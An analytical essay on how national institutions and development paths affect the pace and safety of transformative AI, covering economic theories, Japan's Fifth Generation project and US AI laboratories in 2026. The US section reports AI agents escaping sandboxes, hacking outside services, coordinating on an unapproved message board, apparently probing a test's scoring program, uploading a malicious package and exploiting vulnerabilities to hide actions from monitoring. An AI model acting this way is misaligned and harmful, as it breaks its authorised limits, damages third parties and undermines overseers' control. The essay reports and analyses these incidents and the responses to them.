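# How national institutions and development paths affect the pace and safety of transformative AI

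## What it means for a country to take its own path to transformative AI

A country takes its own path to transformative AI when it develops advanced AI under its own institutions, goals and timetable. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Governments disagree about how soon it might arrive, and they have made different arrangements for building it. In the United States, private companies determine the pace of development. China's government steers firms that compete with one another. The European Union passed a law on AI while it had few laboratories near the frontier, and South Korea's government has held a competition to develop a national model. With every such path, it is uncertain whether the country can keep up with the leaders and whether the systems it builds will be safe.

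Transformative AI is defined by its effects, however it works. AI systems that did most of the world's scientific research and engineering would qualify, but a chatbot that speeds up office correspondence would not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. One could come without the other, since a system that did only research might transform an economy and still be very bad at running a school.

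A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. A single training run can occupy several thousand specialised chips for weeks. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters (the numbers fixed by training) so that anyone can download and run it, as Meta has done with its Llama series. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as when a laboratory puts a million questions to a rival's model and trains a smaller model on the answers.

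Open weights and distillation make it harder to say whether a country's AI is its own. Many governments want sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that they control themselves, though the degree of control they want varies widely. A national model may perform well because of domestic engineers' work or because it was built on a foreign model's parameters, and a test score alone doesn't show which.

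### Four assumptions

The claim that a country can go its own way and come out both competitive and safe bundles together four assumptions:

1. The country can obtain the inputs: compute, energy, data, money and skilled people.
2. Starting late, or going slowly on purpose, does not leave it permanently behind.
3. Its own rules can make its own systems safe.
4. Other countries' systems do not undo that safety.

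These can fail separately. The supply of inputs is very uneven. The United States and China together account for over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026). One American company, Nvidia, supplied about 92 percent of the processors that train large language models, according to *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025). A middle power (a country with substantial resources that is neither the United States nor China) therefore has to buy from abroad, and an export control, meaning a government restriction on selling or supplying a technology to foreigners, can shut it out. Good domestic institutions can do little about that in the short run.

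Whether a late start matters depends on whether leads last, which researchers have also studied through simulation. Latecomers have benefited from copying leaders before. Western Europe grew fast after the Second World War by adopting American mass production, as Frey recounts. But mass production changed fairly little while Europeans copied it. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, the leader may advance faster than anyone can copy. Open-weight models and distillation help followers keep up by giving them access to part of the leader's progress at a fraction of the cost.

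The assumption about domestic rules holds only if a country has more than a parliament willing to pass them. It also needs a method for building safe systems, which a law cannot supply, and officials who understand what they regulate. Nagar and Eaves warn that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or even years behind the cutting edge. Even a country that meets all these conditions is still exposed to systems built abroad. For example, a criminal group could attack its hospitals with the help of a foreign open-weight model, and high standards for domestic laboratories would not prevent it.

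The assumptions are also in tension with each other. Testing a system properly takes time, so a country that takes safety seriously relies more on the assumption that being slow does no lasting damage. A country short of compute can build on a foreign model, but the model's developers will already have made many of the decisions that affect how safe the result is.

### Why institutions might matter

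Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, define institutions as sets of rules, formal or informal, that people generally follow. To explain why institutions matter for AI, Nagar and Eaves draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population, and the shortage of labour pushed wages up everywhere. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold pay down, and serfdom hardened there. Lords in the west did not, so workers gained power and feudalism weakened. The shock turned a modest difference in institutions into a very large one, and Acemoglu and Robinson call such a moment a critical juncture. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be another, partly because it affects so many sectors at once and partly because law changes so much more slowly than the technology.

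American social media platforms, for example, at first took down deepfakes (convincing AI-made forgeries of real people) when someone reported them as copyright infringement, but left them up when someone reported them as a violation of privacy. Specific law existed for copyright complaints but not for privacy complaints. China adopted rules against deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly.

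This is decent evidence that old rules shape how a society receives AI, but much weaker evidence that they shape how fast a country can build it. Nagar and Eaves list unequal access to chips and energy among the causes of divergence, but such access is hardly an institution. Linking institutions to the pace of invention requires older theories, which scholars first developed without large language models in mind.

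### Liberal and coordinated economies

The best known of these accounts, by Hall and Soskice in 2001, starts from the firm, which has to solve problems in five areas: wages and working conditions, training, finance, relations with other firms, and the cooperation of its own employees. In a liberal market economy, of which the United States is the usual example, firms do this mainly through competitive markets, formal contracts and internal hierarchy. In a coordinated market economy such as Germany, they rely more on lasting relationships, through business associations and works councils and with owners who do not insist on quick profits. Hall and Soskice treat the two types as the ends of a spectrum along which many countries lie.

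From this they predict that liberal economies should do better at radical innovation, which means entirely new goods, substantial shifts in product lines or major changes to the production process. A firm there can hire experts for a new venture knowing that it can dismiss them if the venture fails, and it can buy another company to get its technology. Scientists can take an idea to venture capitalists. Coordinated economies should do better at incremental innovation, which means continuous small improvements to what a firm already makes, because skilled workers with secure jobs can suggest improvements without fearing that they will eliminate their own positions. The same security makes it hard to rebuild an organisation from scratch.

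For evidence they turned to European patents in thirty classes of technology. Their measure of a country's specialisation in a class is a subtraction:

*specialisation = (the class's share of the country's patents) − (the class's share of all patents worldwide)*

A positive figure means the country patents more in that class than the world does on average. In both 1983–84 and 1993–94, the German and American profiles were nearly opposite, with Germany strong in fields like mechanical engineering and transport, where progress is typically incremental.

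A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and the pattern did not hold up well in broader tests. *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (Taylor, 2004) examined all the countries in the theory over several decades, using patents and scientific publications, both as simple counts and weighted by citations. It found little of the predicted pattern, and found that the original evidence depended heavily on including the United States, a major outlier, among the liberal economies. *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?* (Akkermans, Castaldi and Los, 2009) compared individual industries using a broader set of indicators. It also rejected the prediction as a general rule, but found that it held in a substantial number of industries.

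Hall and Soskice list software and semiconductors among the fields that call for radical innovation, so a straightforward reading of their theory has liberal economies leading in AI. *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation* (Tonev, 2024) cites a Stanford count for 2023 that seems to fit this reading, with 61 notable AI models from the United States, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. But if the whole pattern depends on one outlier, the United States, we can't tell from the count whether its lead comes from liberal institutions or from its capital, universities and access to chips.

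### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks it is a mistake to focus on invention. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, come to be used across most of the economy and combine well with other advances. Ding argues that a country gains on its rivals when it spreads such a technology through its economy faster than they do, wherever it was invented. To do this, a country needs not only a small group of world-class scientists but also schools and training systems that produce a broad base of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary firms. The resulting productivity gains often take decades to appear.

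Ding contrasts this with the view that power goes to whoever dominates the leading new industries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), goes through his cases. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread basic chemical processes across many more industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and looked set to overtake the United States, but computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy. Ding also applied the argument to AI in the book, where he judged the United States better placed than China, which is stronger in research spending and patent counts than in its firms' use of software. He applied it to AI again in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

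If Ding is right, a middle power could prosper without ever training a frontier model, as long as its firms used other people's models well. The first two assumptions would then matter much less. But the country would depend on foreign platforms, and two of the reviewers, Wei and Solingen, suspect that this dependence could become a bottleneck too.

In the same roundtable, Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. He argues that a government cannot do much with the advice to spread general-purpose technologies if it cannot tell in advance which ones they will be. This objection is weaker for AI than for, say, green energy, because most people now expect AI to be general-purpose. Wei and Solingen raise a harder question for transformative AI. They ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. The long delays Ding describes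 exist because societies need time to train people. An AI system that could do engineers' work would shorten those delays, and being first to build it might then matter more than it did with electricity.

### Catching up and exploring

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, agrees that no single set of institutions is best, and argues that the right choice depends on how far a country is from the technological frontier. In his view, centralised bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, whereas decentralised systems are better at discovering new technology. He draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners can process data but struggle to gather knowledge held by people on the spot. Officials can compare factories that all make a standard product and punish the slack ones, but they have no benchmark when nobody knows what the product should be.

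The Soviet Union is his clearest case. Nikita Khrushchev tried to create a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, and it had capable scientists. But government officials directed all the work, while engineers in California moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once. Japan is a milder case. About two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving processes, and by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. But when the centre of innovation shifted to software, the close ties between firms that had sped up these improvements kept newcomers out. In the United States, by contrast, antitrust policy had forced IBM to sell software separately from hardware and had broken up AT&T.

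Ding attributes the same stall in Japan to the slow spread of computers. Hall and Soskice would attribute it to an economy organised around families of companies, which suited the large-scale production of existing goods. All of these accounts fit Japan's experience, so it isn't evidence for one over another.

Frey's evidence from AI is weaker than his historical evidence. He noted that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning, while leaner methods passed 20 percent. But in December 2024, nine months before his article came out, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with more compute. Frey could fairly reply that the jump came from new training methods as well as size. Still, a heavily funded firm achieved it, rather than the many small experimenters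 he places his hopes in.

*Political decentralization and technological innovation* (Taylor, 2007) also challenges Frey's case directly with statistics. It compared countries by their patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports, and found that decentralised states innovate no more than centralised ones. France, Sweden, Israel and Finland have centralised governments and work at or near the technological frontier, while Australia, Austria and India are decentralised and have not had the success of the United States or Germany. But Taylor measured how governments divide power, through federalism or between branches of the state, and a country with a centralised government can still have competitive markets. The result therefore weakens the part of Frey's case that rests on political structure, such as the decline of experiments by China's provinces, but mostly does not affect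 the part about competition between firms.

It is still disputed whether reaching transformative AI is a matter of pursuing a known target or of finding new ideas. A country that wants to match last year's frontier model has a known target, and Frey's own argument suggests that a determined ministry might do well at it. If the remaining work requires ideas that nobody has had yet, the same ministry would hinder progress.

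### Four dials between state-led and market-led

Frey's warning applies to companies as well as governments. In September 2025 he estimated that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI held about 70 percent of the commercial market for language models. A market-led path can therefore be centralised, without many independent experiments. In what Hall and Soskice call a coordinated economy, firms rather than the state do most of the coordinating. Later scholars added a "state-permeated" type, in which the state holds economic as well as political control. Tonev places China in this category, which still includes a great deal of private enterprise.

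It is more useful to treat state-led and market-led development as the ends of a scale. In state-led development, the government sets the goals and directs much of the money, data or computing power. In market-led development, private firms and investors decide what to build and how fast. Real projects fall somewhere between, depending on four factors that can vary independently.

The first is who pays. The state or private investors can fund a laboratory outright, but much funding involves both. Frey describes how licences, credit and contracts in China now go preferentially to politically reliable conglomerates. Such a firm's money may be private, but the firm has it in good part because of the state.

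Choosing the goal is separate from paying for the work. At Zelenograd, the Soviet state did both. Under France's postwar system of indicative planning, the government set economic targets to coordinate investment, and companies could follow them with their own money. A government can also fund research and let the researchers decide what to work on.

China and the United States also differ in who can stop an AI project. This difference matters most for safety, and comparing who funds the two countries' laboratories would not reveal it. Frey counts DeepSeek, a Chinese AI start-up, among the innovative firms without strong political connections. The authorities may leave such a company alone while its work suits national goals, but it has little legal protection if they change their minds. In the United States, the AI companies that made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023 did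 so voluntarily, as Tonev notes, so the decision to halt a project stayed with them.

The last difference between national paths is who bears the loss when a project fails. In a liberal economy, shareholders lose money and employees lose jobs, and Hall and Soskice argue that the ease of dismissal is part of what makes risky ventures attractive. In Japan, where large firms customarily offered many workers lifetime employment, more of the cost stayed with the firm. When a state programme fails, taxpayers bear the loss. With advanced AI, the loss may also come from an accident or an attack, and the people harmed may have had no part in choosing the goal and no power to stop the work. Some of them may live in countries whose rules never applied to the laboratory.

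## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national effort to build computers that could reason. MITI set the project's goal, paid its whole budget and committed it to one technical approach, which puts it very near the state-led end of the scale. By its end, researchers had built most of the machinery they had promised, but Japan's computer industry had little use for it.

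MITI's earlier computer projects had mostly helped Japanese manufacturers catch up with foreign ones. By the late 1970s they had largely caught up, and officials wanted original research, with its risks. According to Koichi Furukawa, a participant whose account Kahaner (1993) relays in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, a committee met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to decide what to build. It considered options including high-performance workstations and supercomputers for scientific calculation, and settled on machines that would draw logical inferences from stored knowledge.

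### Logic as a programming language

In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out the answer from them instead of carrying out a list of steps, as it would with a conventional program. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rules that mothers and fathers are parents and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for Yumi's grandparents, the computer will work out that Aiko is one, although nobody entered that fact. Each step in working this out is a logical inference, and engineers rated their machines in logical inferences per second.

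Expert knowledge in fields like medicine and law seemed to come in the form of such rules, which made the approach attractive for AI. Many inferences also don't depend on one another, so a machine with many processors could make them at the same time. The committee aimed for a prototype with 1,000 processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. The plans also called for software that could converse in natural language and let people without specialised knowledge write programs easily, according to Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*.

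The researchers started with Prolog, a logic language from Europe. Prolog tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first leads nowhere, which suits a single processor much better than a thousand. So one of the researchers, Ueda, designed a language called Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1. Each rule in it begins with a guard, a condition that the machine checks first. The machine commits to one rule whose guard holds and drops the others, and separate processors can then work on the rest of that rule at the same time. The drawback is that the machine no longer goes back to search the alternatives by itself. The project changed its language partway through, but it stayed with logic programming and with special machines to run it.

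### An institute of borrowed engineers

MITI housed the project in a new body in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under Kazuhiro Fuchi of the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who created the AI language LISP, described an early visit in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He found about forty engineers and computer scientists there, all under 35, on three-year loans from the leading computer companies. By 1989 ICOT had 90 researchers.

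MITI had hoped that the companies would pay as well. Eight of them, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, agreed to send researchers at the government's expense but declined to contribute money, so the budget was half what MITI had proposed. Cusumano attributes their refusal partly to the research, which was risky and had no immediate commercial use. The companies also disliked how the project was organised. In earlier projects, a small staff had drawn up plans and contracted the work out, and a firm could use the funds to subsidise its own research. ICOT put most researchers in shared laboratories with common targets, which made it hard for any one firm to gain an advantage. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, seemed enthusiastic.

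Furukawa gives the budget for the main project, and Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, gives it for the two years that followed:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | about 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | about 22 |
| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | about 21 |
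| Extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |
| Follow-on | 1993–94 | Moving the software to ordinary computers | 2.6 |

The project's first eleven years cost about 54 billion yen, or $417 million by Ishikawa's conversion in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). ICOT's headcount understates the effort, because another 500 people worked on the project at subcontracted companies in fiscal 1991, according to Uchida. Two years later there were 40 researchers at ICOT and 50 people from the companies.

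### Promises and results

Engineers built five models of parallel inference machine (PIM). ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* puts the total at about 1,000 processors. The Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) Computer Museum lists 512 processors for one model and 256 for another, so the figure of 1,000 seems to combine several machines.

The larger PIM model probably reached the bottom of the target range. Furukawa forecast that by about 2000 a single circuit board would make 20 million inferences per second, 100 times as many as a PIM board. Each PIM processor filled one board, so this implies roughly 200,000 inferences per second per processor, or about 100 million for the larger model if all 512 processors sustained that speed. Furukawa did not expect machines to reach the upper target of 1 billion until around 2000.

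The parallel software was a clear success. ICOT's researchers wrote a theorem prover, MGTP, whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. This is difficult because nobody can predict which branches of a proof search will grow, so the program has to divide the work as it runs. The researchers and their Australian colleagues used MGTP to settle open problems in quasigroup theory, a branch of algebra.

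ICOT achieved much less on the goals that sounded most like artificial intelligence. As of late 1989, Cusumano saw only limited progress towards tools for intelligent or automatic programming. When McCarthy visited, he asked who was working on common sense, his own field, and learned that nobody was. He expected the parallel machines to succeed because building them was straightforward engineering, but he doubted the other goals because they required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He wrote this in 1983, so it is better evidence than the many explanations people offered after the project ended.

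When the project ended, a committee convened by MITI rated the results highly as academic work but found them too far from the market's needs for computer companies to commercialise within a few years.

### Why ordinary computers won

Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, wrote that he and other believers in the approach had expected ten years' work to show beyond doubt that it was superior. He judged that ICOT's applications showed only that it was practical. Shapiro, whose own logic language was one of the models for Guarded Horn Clauses, blamed this mainly on the artificial setting. He thought that the people who needed the applications should have built them where they needed them.

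ICOT's special hardware also had a cost disadvantage. Chip makers were fitting four times as many logic gates on a chip every three years, which benefited ICOT's machines as well as general-purpose processors. But manufacturers of general-purpose processors could spread the cost of each new design over very large sales, while ICOT was building a handful of machines for itself.

Researchers in the follow-on project wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into C, a standard language that runs on almost any computer. According to Uchida's figures, KLIC made 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC workstation, at least ten times the rate implied for a PIM processor. The comparison is rough, because the PIM figure is for parallel work and the others are for a single processor, but a commercial workstation was clearly faster than a processor designed specifically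 for this work.

Before KLIC, all the major software ran only on PIMs, so few people outside ICOT could use it. Tick (1992) noted in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers regarded the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. General-purpose parallel machines came onto the market only around the end of the project, so the planners could not have bought one in 1982.

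### The defenders' case

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object that critics judge the project by the wrong standard. They say its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. This could be an excuse made up afterwards, but Fuchi said something similar early on, telling the magazine *Creative Computing* (1984) that individual companies could pursue short-term benefits without a national project. However, MITI had expected those companies to pay a large share of the cost, which suggests it thought the results would be worth something to them.

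The best argument in the project's defense is that it trained researchers. About 30 people from the project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and many earned doctorates for their work on it. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that a temporary institute staffed by researchers on loan worked well in Japan, where researchers seldom changed employers. They also credited the project with spreading the knowledge it created, though they doubted that it could be a model for others.

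ICOT also gave away its software, releasing 77 programs in 1992. By late 1994, people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files. Downloads are weak evidence of use, especially since many of the programs needed a PIM, but dozens of universities did teach parallel programming with KLIC. Almost any well-funded, open research institute might have produced these benefits, so they are not much of an argument for logic programming.

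### Alarm abroad

Foreign governments reacted before ICOT had built anything. A British delegation of academics, civil servants and business people attended the international conference in October 1981 where MITI announced the project. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. As McCarthy summarises it, they argued that knowledge engineering (building programs from what experts know) would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete.

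Britain's Alvey Programme funded research in information technology, including knowledge engineering, from 1984 to 1990. The European Commission set up a similar programme, ESPRIT. American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The US Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, more than twice what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, which had inspired the initiative. The initiative covered chips, computer architecture and AI software, and its aims included tanks that could navigate on their own.

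This is good evidence that announcing a national programme can be enough to provoke rivals. Japan's openness did not prevent the reaction. It had invited Britain to take part, and ICOT welcomed foreign visitors and published a journal in English. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that government delegations left the 1981 conference believing that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computer products. Their governments copied Japan's way of organising research more than its technology. Collaborative research between companies and universities became the standard form of government funding in Europe, while the Alvey Programme did not commit to any single technical route.

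It is harder to say how much of this spending the Fifth Generation caused. McCarthy thought that Western countries were ready for another scare, because their productivity was stagnating and Japan was already ahead in cars, and that computer scientists used the project to spur their governments. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the Defense Department had acted only "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge, in a story Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Governments would probably have spent some of the money anyway, on another pretext.

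### Whether the state chose badly

According to the same newspaper story, the project was a reminder that even MITI could misjudge which technologies would matter. The planners were right about parallel processing, which is now essential to AI. But today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data, and hardly anyone builds them from hand-written logical rules. Eight companies that knew the computer business had refused to put money in, but this was an ambiguous warning. Companies have little reason to pay for basic research whose results everyone will share, even when it is worth doing, which is one of the usual arguments for public funding.

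Private investors made a similar mistake. In the 1980s American companies such as Symbolics designed and sold workstations specially for LISP, and general-purpose machines overtook those too. *Introduction to the fifth generation* records that MITI launched the project alongside others in supercomputing and robotics, so Japan had not relied on logic programming alone.

MITI's joint project on chip-making in the late 1970s improved Japanese firms' capabilities, but most of its software projects failed. Cusumano traces several of the failures to technologies and markets that were still changing. In one project, from 1976 to 1981, the members built tools for writing programs in batches just as programmers were moving to interactive terminals, and chose a programming language that never became widely used. This fits Frey's view that coordinated economies are better at improving a known technology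 than at finding a new one. But poor planning and disagreements over objectives also contributed to the failures, and both can happen in market-led countries too.

A single case cannot separate these causes, because the project combined state funding, one technical approach, custom hardware and a ten-year timetable, and nobody ran a version that changed just one of them. The project also provides no evidence on whether a national programme can keep powerful AI safe, because ICOT's systems never became capable enough to be dangerous. If MITI had funded several teams with different approaches, as South Korea's government later did in its contest for a national model, it could have compared logic programming with the alternatives before the ten years were up.

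## The United States: private laboratories set the pace

In the United States, private investors fund a handful of AI companies, which decide what to train and when to release it. The government mostly responds afterwards, and no ministry has played the role that MITI played in the Fifth Generation project. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) slowed their work several times, at first because their systems had broken into other organisations' computers and later for other reasons. Those months provide the best evidence so far on whether companies on a market-led path will restrain themselves.

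### From investors' money to a release date

OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so it can train at its present pace only while investors keep paying. From April to June 2026, it had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The results disappointed some shareholders, who wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Although investors don't choose the models, they pay for growth and can move their money to a rival if a company falls behind.

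The company's executives then decide when to start each stage of a model's development. The first is pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Employees then begin using the model inside the company, partly to help build its successor, and finally the company releases it to customers. Executives can hold a model back at any of these points, and in 2026 they did so at every one.

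Laboratories can speed up AI development by using their own models internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Delaying employees' access to a new model therefore also slows development of the next one.

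The government usually intervenes after a model has been built. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for agencies to examine frontier models before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The government can also intervene abruptly, as it did that month when it cut foreign access to American models.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, and four other services that Fortune does not name (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

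The AI systems were running as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) reconstructs what they did. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

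A company cannot restrain behaviour that it has not detected. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its own technical report. It had also trained models for months while they had access to the message board, and noticed only after the breach, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

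OpenAI's response was much better than its detection. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate and publish. It also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. According to Liu, OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors.

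On 20 September an agent assigned to look up information reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. The monitoring triggered an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI again suspends frontier model training* (2026). In July, OpenAI had taken about a week to trace an attack to its own agents.

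Outsiders have confirmed only part of this improvement. In October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

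Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Its models had reached real outside systems because someone had misconfigured the network isolation at a partner organisation. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

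### The decisions to slow down

| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run for longer | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Some RL training environments and non-essential training | Escapes during outside tests |
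| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | The escape through DNS |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

The source for GPT-6.1 Astra is *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In every case the company's own management made the decision, and no law required it.

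OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company will do when a model reaches certain levels of danger. In August it said that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. It was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had therefore written the rules, was judging whether its own model had triggered them, and was revising them. It may have done all three honestly, but nobody outside the company could overrule it.

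Outsiders also can't easily tell a safety pause from a commercial one. Liu cites online commenters who suspect that laboratories might use safety as an excuse when training runs are going badly. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to dismiss this way, because admitting that a product goes beyond its authorised scope is bad publicity. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted only 11 days, and the public could use ChatGPT throughout.

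Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for voluntary restraint, because the company announced it eleven days after listing its shares and no accident had forced it to. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow. It also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not satisfied by January. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

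Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, but a laboratory that waited 90 days by itself would give its rivals that time to get ahead. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue will fall behind without making the field safer.

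### What the law requires

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The White House has instead relied on an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is one page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

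1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses both.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces the remedies.

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date. These dates make the promises easier to check, but a company that misses them faces only embarrassment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman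 CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for them, but the question is fair because the companies hire their own auditors.

State laws do have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own frameworks, which makes their promises partly enforceable. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so the largest fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue. Illinois also has a law, SB 315, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

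A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also encourages them to promise less. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. Regulators have limited power over a company's pace if they can enforce only what it chose to write down.

Federal agencies can still apply older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies. These laws can be used to punish a company for harm it has done, but they don't require it to get approval before a training run.

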